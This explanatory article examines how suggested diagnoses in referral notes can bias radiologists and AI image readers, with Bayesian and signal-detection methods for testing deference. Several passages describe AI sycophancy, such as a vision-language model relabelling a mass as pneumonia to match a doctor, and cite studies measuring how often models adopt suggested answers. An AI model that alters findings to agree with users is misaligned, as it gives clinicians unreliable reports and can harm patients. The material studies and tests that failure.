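# Suggestive referral notes and deference risk in AI reading of medical images

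## Referral notes and the AI systems that read them

A referral note is the text a clinician sends with a scan request. In it, the clinician describes the patient's symptoms and history, asks a question, and often names a suspected disease. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, read the note alongside the scan, and some AI systems now do the same. The note usually helps, but the clinician's suspicion is sometimes wrong, and a radiologist or AI system may then report what the note suggests instead of what the image shows.

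In a hypothetical case, a family doctor sends a 58-year-old man for a chest X-ray and writes "cough and fever, likely pneumonia". The X-ray shows a rounded, sharply edged mass high in the right lung and no infection. A reader who looks at the image alone describes the mass and advises a CT scan. A reader who starts from the note mistakes the mass for infected lung and writes "consistent with pneumonia", and the man goes home with antibiotics. The mistaken report looks sound because it is fluent, describes a shadow in the right place and agrees with the doctor.

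The reader who wrote the report showed deference, which means giving the note's suggestion more weight than its reliability warrants, so that the reported finding matches the note even though the image contradicts it. Pneumonia was a fair guess by the doctor, and on another film, with a faint haze that might be infection or nothing, the same note would have pushed the reader towards the right answer. This makes the problem difficult for anyone who builds or buys an AI reader, because ignoring every note loses useful information, but a system that trusts every note will sometimes report the doctor's guess as a finding.

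### What the note contains and how it reaches the reader

*The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, a systematic review by Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020), lists what a referral note can include: the current problem, past and coexisting illness, medications, allergies, whether the patient has fasted, the suspected diagnosis and the question to answer. Few notes include all of these. *Assessing completeness of clinical histories accompanying imaging orders* (Larson, 2025) uses a shorter list of five: relevant past history, what is wrong, when it began, where it is, and the clinician's concern. The emergency order form at Stanford, where Larson worked, prompts for most of these with an example, "2 days RLQ pain, concern for appendicitis" (RLQ is the right lower quadrant of the abdomen).

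The suggested diagnosis usually appears in the concern, though the other parts of the note can imply one on their own, as cough and fever imply pneumonia. McKee (2024), in *AI Can Help Determine the Completeness of Clinical Histories*, contrasts a bare "check lungs" with a note about a 47-year-old smoker who has lost weight, has coughed for three weeks and may have a tumour. The fuller note is far more useful, but it is also the only one of the two that could mislead a reader.

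Hospitals require the note to help justify the examination and to tell the radiologist what the clinician wants to know, purposes that have little to do with suggesting a diagnosis. X-rays and CT scans expose patients to ionising radiation, and *Assessment of Reason for Exam Imaging Reporting and Data System (RI-RADS)* (Parillo, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2024) explains that radiologists need the request to judge whether an examination is worth that exposure. In *Survey on the radiology report at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital* (Thormahlen, Wessels and Viljoen, 2024), 23 of the 26 radiologists questioned in Johannesburg wanted a clinical question on every form.

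Staff also use the referral note to choose the scan's protocol, which includes its settings, the part of the body it covers, and whether the patient receives a contrast agent, a substance that makes vessels and organs stand out. The note therefore affects the image before anyone reads it. *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* (Onder, Yarasir and colleagues, 2021) describes a 77-year-old woman with a history of kidney stones and pain in her lower abdomen. Her doctors ordered a CT scan without contrast to look at the stones and the urinary tract. The radiologist reported only a shrunken left kidney and missed a perforated colon cancer. Scans without contrast are poorly suited to detecting bowel disease, although the inflammation beside the colon was clearly visible. Hiding the note from the radiologist might have prevented the error, but the patient would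 still have had the wrong kind of scan.

Castillo and colleagues describe two routes for a request from the clinician to the radiologist. Either it goes to the radiographer, who takes the images and sends them to the radiologist with the request, or the radiologist receives it first, picks the protocol and passes the job to the radiographer. The text can change on the way. In some departments clerks copy the order into the radiology system, and *Project to improve the transcription of clinical order information* found that 34% of these copies partly differed from the order because the indication was inadequate. The share was 15% after a short training session. At Stanford, the software often fills spare comment fields with the words "See Comments", so an AI system connected to the wrong field would receive those words as the patient's history.

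### What each kind of AI system sees

An image-only detector receives pixels and returns a score or a mark on the image, such as a box around a possible lung nodule. Because it never receives the referral note, it gives the mass in the invented case the same score whether the doctor wrote "likely pneumonia", "rule out cancer" or nothing at all. However, Alfattni (2026) points out in *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* that such a model cannot take account of clinical context that is absent from the pixels. In practice, the note can still influence the diagnosis, because the radiologist who looks at the box has usually read the note. And where developers took the training labels from old radiology reports, the radiologists who wrote them had probably read notes too, so some of their deference could survive in the labels.

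Other systems combine the image with text, and the stage at which they do so matters for supervision. Alfattni, who reviewed 111 publications, distinguishes several designs. In late fusion, separate models make predictions from the image and the text, and the system then merges the results. Alfattni considers these systems easier to audit, since a supervisor can still look up the image model's own prediction. In early fusion, the system joins image and text features before making any prediction. In intermediate fusion, the text interacts with the image inside the network, so the patient's history can affect how much weight a region of the lung receives, much as it would for a good radiologist. But the supervisor then has no separate reading of the image to check unless someone reruns the system without the note. Some developers offer attention maps, which colour the regions that the model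 weighted most, but Alfattni warns against treating these as valid explanations by themselves.

Vision-language models take images and text together and answer in text, so they belong with the systems that combine the two early. A report drafter built on one may receive the X-ray and the referral note as a single input and produce both findings and a conclusion. The mass on the X-ray and the words "likely pneumonia" in the note can both influence every sentence of the draft.

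Some pipelines may also retrieve the patient's earlier reports, and any errors in those reports carry forward. Onder and colleagues describe a man with a history of cancer of the larynx whose follow-up scans kept showing scar tissue at the top of both lungs. Each report noted the scarring, and radiologists who relied on those reports missed a growing tumour inside the scar until it was large. A model given old reports could make the same mistake.

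A pipeline may also write the clinical summary itself. In August 2026, Serapio, Chen and colleagues published *Radiologically Relevant Clinical History Summarization with Large Language Models*, in which 20 radiologists compared indications written by referring clinicians with indications written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model then two years old, received the top rating for factual accuracy in 68% of evaluations and for comprehensiveness in 37%, compared with 50% and 7% for the clinicians. According to AuntMinnie's *Can LLMs fill the communication gap with referring clinicians?*, each model worked from the clinician's original indication and the ten most recent notes in the patient's record. A mistaken suspicion in the original indication can therefore reappear in the summary, better written and accompanied by supporting history. The radiologists rated usefulness,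 and an editorial published with the study acknowledged that it is still unknown whether the richer summaries lead to more correct diagnoses.

A buyer can't tell from a product's name whether it uses the referral note, because the same model can run with or without the note, depending on which fields the hospital connects. It is better to ask the vendor for a written list of inputs for the version on offer. There is also little evidence from routine use. Alfattni found that the literature was mostly retrospective, with few prospective studies and few measurements of workflow or patient outcomes.

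### How often notes are incomplete or wrong

Lacson and colleagues (2018) compared the requests for 315 scans (MRI of the lower spine and CT of the abdomen and pelvis) with the fuller notes that clinicians had made about the same patients. According to the summary in Castillo and colleagues, incomplete or inaccurate text in 135 of the requests (43%) could have affected the interpretation. The figure counts requests that could have hampered or misled a reader, not changed diagnoses.

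Later audits also found that incomplete notes are normal, but their figures vary, partly because they define completeness differently. Larson had a language model check 48,942 emergency histories and found all five parts in 26.2%. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Can radiology requisition quality reflect clinical reasoning?*, graded 1,291 emergency CT requests at a Shanghai hospital on whether they gave a working diagnosis, clinical information and a diagnostic question; 22.2% earned the top grade. One of their examples of the bottom grade is a request for a knee scan that reads "11111". Parillo and colleagues applied the same scheme to 762 inpatient requests in Italy and gave the top grade to 1%. In Marrakech, El Hajjami, Bouktib and colleagues (2025), in *Incomplete Radiology Requests Are the Norm*, passed 82% of 400 requests, but five of the eight items on their checklist were administrative,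 such as the date and the physician's name. Only 67% of the forms stated the clinical question.

For deference, the share of notes that name a suspicion matters more than the share that are complete, because a blank note gives the system nothing to defer to. Larson found a clinical concern in 68.0% of histories, from 61.5% for plain X-rays to 83.5% for ultrasound, counting general questions as well as named diseases. Parillo and colleagues found a working diagnosis in 31%. Developers can therefore expect a mixture, and a system tested only on well-formed notes will receive many poorly formed ones in a hospital.

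Completeness audits don't measure how often the disease named on a referral form is wrong. The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who studied forms that listed an average of 0.41 possible diagnoses, of which 0.08, or roughly one in five, matched the diagnosis in the final CT report. Clinicians order scans partly to rule diseases out, so an unmatched suspicion may have been sensible, and the figure is not an error rate for doctors. A single radiologist did the scoring with an unvalidated method, and the radiologists who wrote the CT reports could see the forms, which may have produced some of the matches. The result is still concerning for AI systems that treat the note as evidence, because a disease named on a form in that hospital was usually not the disease in the report.

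*Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) reports a much smaller figure. Doctors at a US Army medical centre reviewed 1,269 radiology errors over eight years and attributed 2% to an inaccurate or incomplete history. This does not contradict Lacson's 43%, because Lacson counted risks rather than mistakes. The doctors also assigned each error one main cause, so a misreading that began with a plausible but wrong note could easily have been classified as faulty reasoning (9%) or a missed abnormality (42%).

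Gaps in referral notes can also cause harm, because readers fill them with assumptions. Onder and colleagues describe a 75-year-old woman with a worsening cough whose CT report mentioned leftover tumour and the effects of radiotherapy, although she had never had cancer. The request had left out her long exposure to biomass smoke, which explained the changes, and the radiologist had assumed she had a history of cancer. The referring doctor noticed the error, and the patient was not harmed.

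### Measures of accuracy and names for the errors

Scoring a reader requires a reference standard, the best available evidence of what the patient had, such as a biopsy result. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the reader flags, or true positives / (true positives + false negatives). Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the reader clears, or true negatives / (true negatives + false positives). Suppose 100 of 1,000 chest X-rays show pneumonia. A reader who flags 80 of those 100 and clears 810 of the other 900 has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

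Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which an image counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more pneumonia but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

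A note can make a reader readier to report disease or better at detecting it, and these measures help separate the two effects. If someone adds "likely pneumonia" to all 1,000 requests, the words carry no information, because the sick and the well both have them, but they may make a reader readier to say yes. If the reader now flags 92 of the 100 patients with pneumonia and 225 of the 900 without it, sensitivity rises to 92% while specificity falls to 75%. The reader has moved along much the same curve and is no better at telling the two groups apart, although reporting sensitivity alone would make the change look like an improvement. Notes that do track the disease can raise the whole curve.

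Anchoring means fixing on an early piece of information and adjusting too little when later evidence conflicts with it. Confirmation bias means actively searching for support for a favoured hypothesis. Onder and colleagues illustrate both biases with the case of a ten-year-old girl who had been in a road accident. The radiologist saw a collapsed left lung and an apparent break in the main airway, and diagnosed a torn bronchus. A clinician telephoned to say that inserting the breathing tube had been difficult, and asked whether a blocked airway could explain the collapse. The radiologist dismissed the idea and searched the literature for exceptional cases that fitted a tear. On the second day after admission, the lung had largely reinflated and a tear looked unlikely. The radiologist had anchored on their own first impression, and the clinician's suggestion was the better one, so a rule telling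 an AI reader to disregard clinicians would not have helped in this case.

Framing bias limits the reading to the situation the referral describes, as when the request about kidney stones drew attention away from the colon. Satisfaction of search, in which a reader misses other abnormalities after finding one, can cause the same kind of omission even when the note has no influence.

In research on language models, sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. For example, a vision-language model might describe the mass in the invented X-ray, then withdraw that finding when the doctor types "surely that is pneumonia". Deference to a referral note does not require such an exchange. The note may come from a doctor who never uses the system, and the model may receive it as a field in the record before reporting any findings. A model that resists pressure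 from a user may still defer to a note, so developers have to test for the two separately.

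## How much weight a suspected diagnosis deserves

A reader is right to take the referral note into account, because pneumonia is more common among patients with cough and fever than among patients sent for a routine chest X-ray before surgery. Bayes' rule gives the weight the note deserves.

### Bayes' rule applied to a note

The rule is simplest to write in terms of odds, which are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. A 20% probability of disease is odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25.

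posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a patient has the disease before a piece of evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are those odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often that evidence turns up in patients with the disease as in patients without it.

In this illustrative example, 1,000 of 10,000 patients sent for a chest X-ray have pneumonia, so the prior odds are 0.11. Doctors write "likely pneumonia" for 200 of the 1,000 who have it (20%) and 800 of the 9,000 who don't (8.9%), so the note has a likelihood ratio of 2.25. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 0.25, so a patient with this note has a 20% chance of pneumonia before anyone looks at the X-ray. The X-ray findings then multiply these odds by their own likelihood ratio.

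The note should inform the prior, meaning how likely each diagnosis was before the image was read, because the doctor's words do not change the image. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an opacity, a pale patch on the X-ray that could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia the more likely cause, while cancer becomes more likely without a cough. The patch is the same in both patients, so their reports should describe it the same way, though they may reach different conclusions. The one exception is a note about pain at a particular spot, which can improve the reading by making the reader look there again and find a real fracture. Anyone can then check that the fracture is there.

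### Counting the suspicion twice

Of the 1,000 patients with the note, 200 have pneumonia. An image-only AI with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 170 of those 200 and 80 of the other 800, so 68% of the patients it flags have pneumonia. Bayes' rule gives the same figure. The prior odds of pneumonia are 200 to 800, or 0.25, and the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.85 / 0.10, or 8.5. Multiplying the two gives odds of 2.125, which is a probability of 68%.

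Suppose the AI also receives the note, and its suggestive wording raises the AI's sensitivity to 0.95 and lowers its specificity to 0.70. The AI then flags 190 patients who have pneumonia and 240 who don't, so only 44% of its positives are correct. It misses 10 patients with pneumonia instead of 30, which a hospital may well want, but each positive is much weaker evidence than before.

A clinician who doesn't know that the AI used her referral note will give its positive result too much weight. If she starts with a 20% suspicion and treats the result as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8.5, she will put the probability of the diagnosis at 68%, when the true figure is 44%. Her estimate is too high because it counts her suspicion twice, once as her starting probability and once through its effect on the AI.

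Double counting can happen even when the AI weighs the note perfectly. Such an AI might correctly combine the note and the image and report a 68% probability of pneumonia. If the clinician assumes that this figure describes an average patient with this film and adjusts it for her suspicion, she multiplies the odds by 2.25 a second time and arrives at 83%. A more accurate AI would not prevent this error, so she needs to know whether the figure already accounts for the note.

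Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, describe the same hazard in a physician who fails to notice that an AI recommendation already includes key test results. In their model, people who treat shared evidence as independent can make worse decisions after receiving an informative AI signal. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, calculate the discount needed. If a person and an AI are equally well informed and share half of their evidence, the logarithm of each one's odds should get two-thirds of full weight, but someone who ignores the overlap gives both full weight. If they share more than half, a person who ignores the overlap and fully trusts the AI can become less accurate as the AI becomes more capable, and some distrust of the AI can be protective.

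The best evidence that clinicians do this comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who gave 227 radiologists chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI agreed with a panel of five chest specialists better than 78% of the radiologists did, yet its predictions did not improve their average performance. In the statistical model that best fitted their answers, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. When the AI's predicted probability was between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, although using the prediction correctly would have lowered them. This AI saw only the image. One that also reads the referral note shares more evidence with the clinician, so treating its prediction as independent would probably do more harm, but the study did not test such a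 system.

### Threshold and discrimination

Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of judgement, puts numbers on the difference between a reader who has become readier to report disease and one who has become better at detecting it. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the evidence from diseased patients and the evidence from healthy ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two groups. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard formulas:

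d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the sensitivity, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is 1.64. A reader with a lower c reports disease more readily.

With the note, the illustrative AI's discrimination (d′) falls slightly, from 2.32 to 2.17, and its decision threshold (c) falls from 0.12 to −0.56. Most of the change therefore comes from the lower threshold. If only the threshold had changed, the AI would have reached the same sensitivity with about 200 false positives instead of 240.

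*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) shows how badly a single rate can mislead. A vision-language model that graded buildings after earthquakes flagged only 27.0% of the unsafe ones. When Zhou altered the model's internal activity along a direction associated with fear, the share rose to 75.7%. The model had become much readier to flag buildings as unsafe (c fell by 1.5) but somewhat worse at telling which ones were (d′ fell by 0.5).

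Such a shift would not change the area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on the threshold. A tester therefore needs sensitivity and specificity with and without the note, and preferably the AI's score for every image, to draw both curves and mark the working threshold on each. Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, asked researchers to provide such marked curves and to estimate how accurate the clinical information itself was.

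The test also has to be large enough. *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging* compared readings of cancer scans with and without history. With history, sensitivity for metastases rose from 48% to 60% and specificity fell from 93% to 92%. By the formulas, discrimination improved slightly and the threshold fell slightly. But each of the three radiologists had only about 16 cases with metastases to find, and neither change was statistically significant.

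A sensible reader accepts weaker evidence for a disease that has become more probable, so a lower threshold is not in itself deference. Under the theory's usual assumptions, c should fall by the natural logarithm of the note's likelihood ratio, divided by d′. If the illustrative AI's original threshold suited the average patient, a note with a likelihood ratio of 2.25 justifies a drop of 0.35. The actual drop was 0.68, which only a ratio of nearly 5 would justify. Even with the right drop, the AI would have produced about 183 true and 141 false positives, so a positive would have been right 57% of the time, rather than the 68% the clinician assumes.

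Some language models overweight prior information in this way. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) told models what share of a set of German texts an AI had written, then asked them to judge the texts. After initial training alone, the models shifted their answers less than the stated share justified. After the further training that turns a model into an assistant, most shifted their answers more than it justified. The task is very different from radiology, but the result suggests that developers should measure how much weight a model gives to a note after that further training.

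### When the note names the wrong disease

Calculations that compare pneumonia with no pneumonia group all other diagnoses together. In the invented case of the 58-year-old man, the X-ray showed a sharply edged mass. Suppose, again for illustration, that the note and the patient's age make pneumonia 60% likely, a tumour 4% and everything else 36%. Suppose also that 2% of pneumonias look like this mass, along with 40% of tumours and 1% of everything else. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling to total 100% gives 51% for a tumour, 38% for pneumonia and 11% for everything else. The tumour is the most likely diagnosis even though the note strongly and wrongly suggested pneumonia.

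A reader who never considers a tumour divides the probability between the other two possibilities and gets 77% for pneumonia. That figure is correct only if a tumour is impossible. The reader has in effect given it a prior of zero, so nothing in the image can raise its probability, and giving the note less weight would not fix this. An AI that answers only "is there pneumonia?" leaves out tumours by design, and a test that scores only that answer will not show that the AI failed to report the mass.

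If an AI searches the image for signs of the diagnosis the clinician suggested and lists the ones it finds, it is selecting evidence based on her hypothesis, and she may grow more confident in a wrong answer. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show mathematically that even a perfectly rational person who mistakes such evidence for an unbiased sample becomes more certain without getting closer to the truth. They also asked 557 people to work out the rule behind number sequences such as 2-4-6, with a chatbot supplying further examples. The rule was that all the numbers were even. When the examples were unrelated to people's guesses, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with its normal behaviour. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often it misleads doctors.

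### The case for using the note

Experiments with human readers suggest that an AI could become less accurate if a hospital hid every note from it. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, seeing the clinical history moved radiologists' estimates 4.0% closer to the specialists' standard, while seeing the AI's predictions did not improve them on average. Loy and Irwig reviewed 16 studies of human readers and found none in which clinical information significantly reduced accuracy.

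Clinicians also want an answer to the question they asked. Castillo and colleagues summarise a study of children's X-rays in which reports gave a feeding tube's position in 95% of cases when clinicians asked for it, and in 31% of the few cases when they did not. An AI that isn't given the question may write an accurate report that doesn't help the doctor who ordered the scan.

A model that resists misleading suggestions may resist correct ones too. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) added suggested answers to factual questions. Half the suggestions were correct, and these were given on questions the model had first got wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions, and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the source was described as trustworthy, Opus 5 still adopted only 27%, while Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. A model like Opus 5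 would do very well on a test made up entirely of misleading referral notes, but the test would not show how much accurate history the model ignores.

These findings justify giving an AI the note, but they don't show that it will use the note well. The 4.0% gain is modest, and Loy and Irwig found smaller benefits from real clinical information than from information constructed by researchers. Higher accuracy with added context also doesn't prove that a model uses the context well. In *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026), adding a brain scan sometimes improved a model's predictions, but replacing the patient's scan with an unrelated image did not consistently make them worse. A model could likewise score well when the notes are accurate while hardly using the image.

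### A working criterion for deference

Shapira and colleagues judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, whether or not the new answer is correct. By that standard, an AI that reports pneumonia on a clear X-ray because the referring doctor suspected it has deferred, even if a CT scan the next day finds pneumonia. They do not say how much weight an opinion deserves in general, but a hospital can estimate the weight a type of referral note deserves by comparing how often it appears among past patients who had the disease and among those who did not.

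An AI reader counts as deferring to a referral note if adding the note to the same image multiplies the odds it gives the suggested diagnosis by more than the note's likelihood ratio, or changes the reported findings in a way the image does not support.

To apply the first half, a tester runs each image with and without the note. If the AI gives pneumonia a 10% probability from the image alone, a note with a likelihood ratio of 2.25 justifies raising that to 20%. An answer of 60% means that the odds rose more than thirteenfold, far more than the note justifies, so the AI is deferring to it. A rise well below the likelihood ratio is also an error, because the AI is underusing the information in the note. For an AI that answers only yes or no, the tester compares the fall in c over a batch of images with the fall that the note justifies.

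For the second half, a radiologist who has not seen the note checks every finding that appeared, disappeared or changed when the tester added it. If the model adds a small fracture that the radiologist can confirm, it has used the note legitimately, but if it relabels a mass as a patch of infection, it has deferred to the note. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) adds a useful reverse check, which keeps the text and swaps in an X-ray with the opposite diagnosis. If the model's answer stays the same, it is based on the text rather than the image.

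The tester can also vary whose opinion the note contains, as *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) did for written judgement tasks. A small Llama model barely changed its judgement when a named stranger held an opinion, but changed it a great deal when the user held the same one. The extra change is sycophancy unless the user is better informed than the stranger.

The likelihood ratio will be uncertain for rare wordings, so testers should group similar notes. It will also differ between hospitals, so they should use local records. The ratio will usually overstate what the note adds to the image, because patients with the most obvious symptoms often have the most obvious abnormalities on their images. Testers should therefore treat the measured ratio as an upper limit on the weight the AI may give the note.

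## What clinical histories do to human readers

Since at least 1963, researchers have tested how radiologists use clinical histories. In most experiments, a true history made radiologists somewhat more accurate, and it helped most reliably when it specified where to look. False histories led them to report abnormalities that the image did not show. Most of the experiments are small and many have design faults, so they are better evidence of the kinds of error a history can cause than of how often it causes them.

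### True histories

In the standard experiment, the same radiologists read the same images twice, weeks or months apart, once with the history and once without. Of the 20 studies that Castillo and colleagues reviewed, 16 followed roughly this plan. Loy and Irwig included only experiments in which nothing but the clinical information changed between readings. Ten of their 16 studies used patients' real histories, and six used plausible ones written by researchers. A later review by Yapp and colleagues, summarised in Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?*, covered 22 studies. Performance improved with a history in 15, did not change significantly in six and fell in one. The three reviews overlap, however. Thirteen of Castillo and colleagues' 20 studies came out before Loy and Irwig finished searching, so much of the agreement between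 the reviews probably comes from the same experiments.

McNeil and colleagues (1983) found in *Paired receiver operating characteristic curves* that clinical histories modestly improved readers' accuracy. Four readers interpreted 89 CT scans of the head, first knowing only the patient's age and sex, and then several weeks later with the full neurological history available at the time of the scan. The average area under the ROC curve rose from 94.4% to 97.7%.

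*Impact of clinical history on film interpretation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 1992) reported a larger gain on the X-rays of 109 patients, about half of them normal. Three pairs of trainees and one pair of qualified radiologists read every film, and the mean area under the ROC curve rose from 0.75 without the history to 0.84 with it. These readers started from a lower level than McNeil's, so they had more room to improve.

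One of the smallest experiments produced the most dramatic result. In 1981 Doubilet and Herman showed radiologists seven chest X-rays with eight subtle abnormalities. According to Castillo and colleagues' summary, the radiologists found 38% of the abnormalities when the history was unrelated to them and 84% when it hinted at them. The radiologists also reported nine abnormalities that were not there, all of which the history had suggested.

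The largest chest X-ray experiment found no benefit from clinical histories. Cooperstein, Good and colleagues (1990) gave five readers 247 films, with and without a history, and looked separately at lung nodules, collapsed lungs and interstitial disease, which affects the tissue between the air sacs. According to the review by Castillo and colleagues, the history made no significant difference for any of the three conditions, though it added about six and a half seconds to each reading. The histories followed a general template that would suit any kind of examination, and the reviewers suspect that this made them less useful. That is reasonable, but the experiment did not compare general histories with specific ones.

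A study of stroke patients suggests that a history also helps less when the image is already clear. Mullins and colleagues (2002) compared the reports of 561 CT scans and 409 MRI scans with the patients' final diagnoses. Radiologists detected 52% of strokes on CT when the request mentioned a possible stroke and 38% when it did not. On MRI, where an early stroke is often much plainer than on CT, they detected about 95% either way. The CT figures may overstate the benefit. Clinicians wrote these requests during ordinary care, and patients whose doctors suspected a stroke may have had larger strokes that were easier to see.

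### Notes that say where to look

The most convincing gains come from notes that give the site of an injury. In *The importance of clinical details when reporting accident and emergency radiographs* (Rickett, Finlay and Jagger, 1992), five radiologists and two emergency doctors read 50 sets of X-rays, 30 with a subtle fracture and 20 without. Each reader had the history and the precise site of the symptoms for half the sets. Six months later, they read all 50 again with the halves swapped. With the clinical details, correct diagnoses rose from 72.3% to 80.3%.

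All of the improvement came from the sets with fractures. Seven readers and 50 sets make 350 readings, of which 253 were correct without the details and 281 with them, a gain of 28. In the fracture group, accuracy rose from 68.1% to 81.4%, or from 143 to 171 of 210 readings, which is also a gain of 28. On the sets without a fracture, the readers made the same number of mistakes with the details as without them.

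Sarwar and colleagues (2014), in *Graphic representation of clinical symptoms*, tested an even purer location cue, a drawing of the foot with the painful spot marked. Seven radiologists read 226 foot examinations, 126 of them with a single fracture displaced by less than a millimetre. Every examination came with a text history, and in each session half also came with the drawing. With the drawing, sensitivity rose from 67% to 73% and specificity changed from 93% to 94%. By the signal detection formulas, discrimination (d′) rose from about 1.92 to 2.17 while the threshold for reporting a fracture (c) barely moved, so the drawing made the radiologists better at finding fractures without making them readier to report them. They were also slightly faster, at 50 seconds per examination instead of 53. They still missed 61% of fractures of the third metatarsal, the long bone behind the middle toe,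 compared with 74% without the drawing.

The patient can feel where the bone hurts, so a note of the pain's location gives the radiologist evidence they would not otherwise have, and it leaves the diagnosis open. The words "likely fracture" give the radiologist a conclusion but no help in checking it.

Some researchers have argued that a suggested diagnosis can also improve what radiologists see. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1986), in *Tentative diagnoses facilitate the detection of diverse lesions in chest radiographs*, compared readings with and without a tentative diagnosis and concluded that it improved perception and not simply decision-making. Castillo and colleagues rated that experiment's quality two out of nine and left it out of their synthesis. In a second experiment two years later, Berbaum's group found that a tentative diagnosis helped with complex lesions but not with simple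 nodules, using a looser significance level than usual (10% instead of 5%). In 1994 the group found that a history helped more when given before viewing than afterwards, which fits the idea that the history guides the search.

Location cues do not always help, and they have a drawback. Von Kummer and colleagues (1996) told six readers of 45 head CTs which side of each patient's body was weak, which indicates the half of the brain to inspect, and found no significant difference. *Radiologic Decision Making Affected by Outcomes Knowledge* (Diagnostic Imaging, 2016) describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists looked for lung lesions on 20 normal and 20 abnormal chest X-rays, then read the same films two weeks later with their attention drawn to one lobe. Their specificity fell inside that lobe and rose outside it, as they became readier to report a lesion where they expected one and less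 ready to report one elsewhere. This helps when the cue is right, but it would make a lesion in another lobe easier to dismiss.

### False histories

When the history is true, the note and the image support the same answer, so a correct reading does not show which of them the radiologist relied on. To find out, researchers have to use cases where the two conflict.

In *Effect of Clinical History on the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*, Babcook, Norman and Coblentz (1993) gave four radiologists chest X-rays of children who either were well or had bronchiolitis, an infection of the small airways. Films that were definitely normal or definitely abnormal came with a true history of "bronchiolitis" or "well child". Half of the equivocal films came with a true history and half with the opposite one. The radiologists listed the signs of bronchiolitis on each film and stated their confidence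 in the diagnosis.

When normal films came with a history of bronchiolitis, the radiologists reported more signs of the disease and were more confident it was present. On the equivocal films, suggestive histories made them report such signs roughly 25% to 50% more often. This is the clearest human example of deference in these studies, because the history changed the findings as well as the conclusion. A radiologist who thought the film looked normal but considered the disease likely from the history could have written that. These radiologists instead reported trapped air or patches of infection, which a doctor reading the report would take for independent evidence.

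Labelling equivocal films of sick children "well child" did not produce the reverse effect, as the radiologists listed about as many signs as they did with the true history. With only 50 films and four readers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Castillo and colleagues list this study among those in which clinical information significantly improved accuracy, but their own table shows more false positives and a slight fall in overall performance.

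*The influence of clinical information on the reporting of CT by radiologists* (Leslie, Jones and Goddard, 2000) studied the errors that occur in real requests. Two of three consultants read each of 50 consecutive CT examinations before and after seeing the clinical information, which produced 100 reports. The information changed 19 of them. Leslie and colleagues could follow up 15 of the changes and judged that ten had made the report more accurate and five less accurate. In three of those five, the clinical information was wrong. The other two show that a true history can also mislead. Castillo and colleagues reverse the three-of-five figure in their table, which lists three harmful changes among five cases with incorrect information. Leslie and colleagues' abstract does not say how many requests contained errors, so it cannot be used to calculate how often a wrong request misleads a radiologist.

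A third experiment produced the most quotable results, but they are also the least reliable. Zhianpour and Janghorbani (2003), in *Effect of Clinical Information on Brain CT Scan Interpretation*, asked three consultants in Iran to read 100 brain scans in three rounds at least a month apart. The consultants had no history in the first round, a true history in the second and a false one invented by one of the researchers in the third. They believed the study was about how consistently radiologists read scans. Zhianpour and Janghorbani report 180 correct readings out of 300 without a history, 267 with a true one and 108 with a false one.

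If those were accuracy figures, a false history would have cut accuracy from 60% to 36%. But they come from agreement between the rounds. The figures for the first radiologist show how the calculation works:

- The radiologist gave the same diagnosis in all three rounds for 60 scans. The table counts these 60 as the correct readings without a history.
- The second-round diagnosis differed from the first for 30 scans. The table adds them to the 60 and reports 90 correct readings with a true history, as if every change had been an improvement.
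- The third-round diagnosis differed from the first for 27 scans. The table subtracts them from the 60 and reports 33 correct readings with a false history. But none of these 27 scans was among the 60, because the 60 are the scans on which the diagnosis never changed.

The same arithmetic reproduces the figures for the other two radiologists. Zhianpour and Janghorbani wrote that evaluating accuracy was not their purpose, although their abstract describes the reports as more or less accurate. They checked changed reports against the patients' later course, but their percentages imply that every change after a true history was right and every change after a false one was wrong. That is hard to believe, because a third of the changes that Leslie and colleagues followed up had made the report worse.

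The counts of changed diagnoses are still usable. The consultants changed their first reading in 87 of 300 cases (29%) when given a true history and in 72 (24%) when given a false one. Radiologists also disagree with their own earlier readings when nothing has changed, and no round repeated the scans under the same conditions to measure how often this happens. The history therefore caused an unknown part of the 24%.

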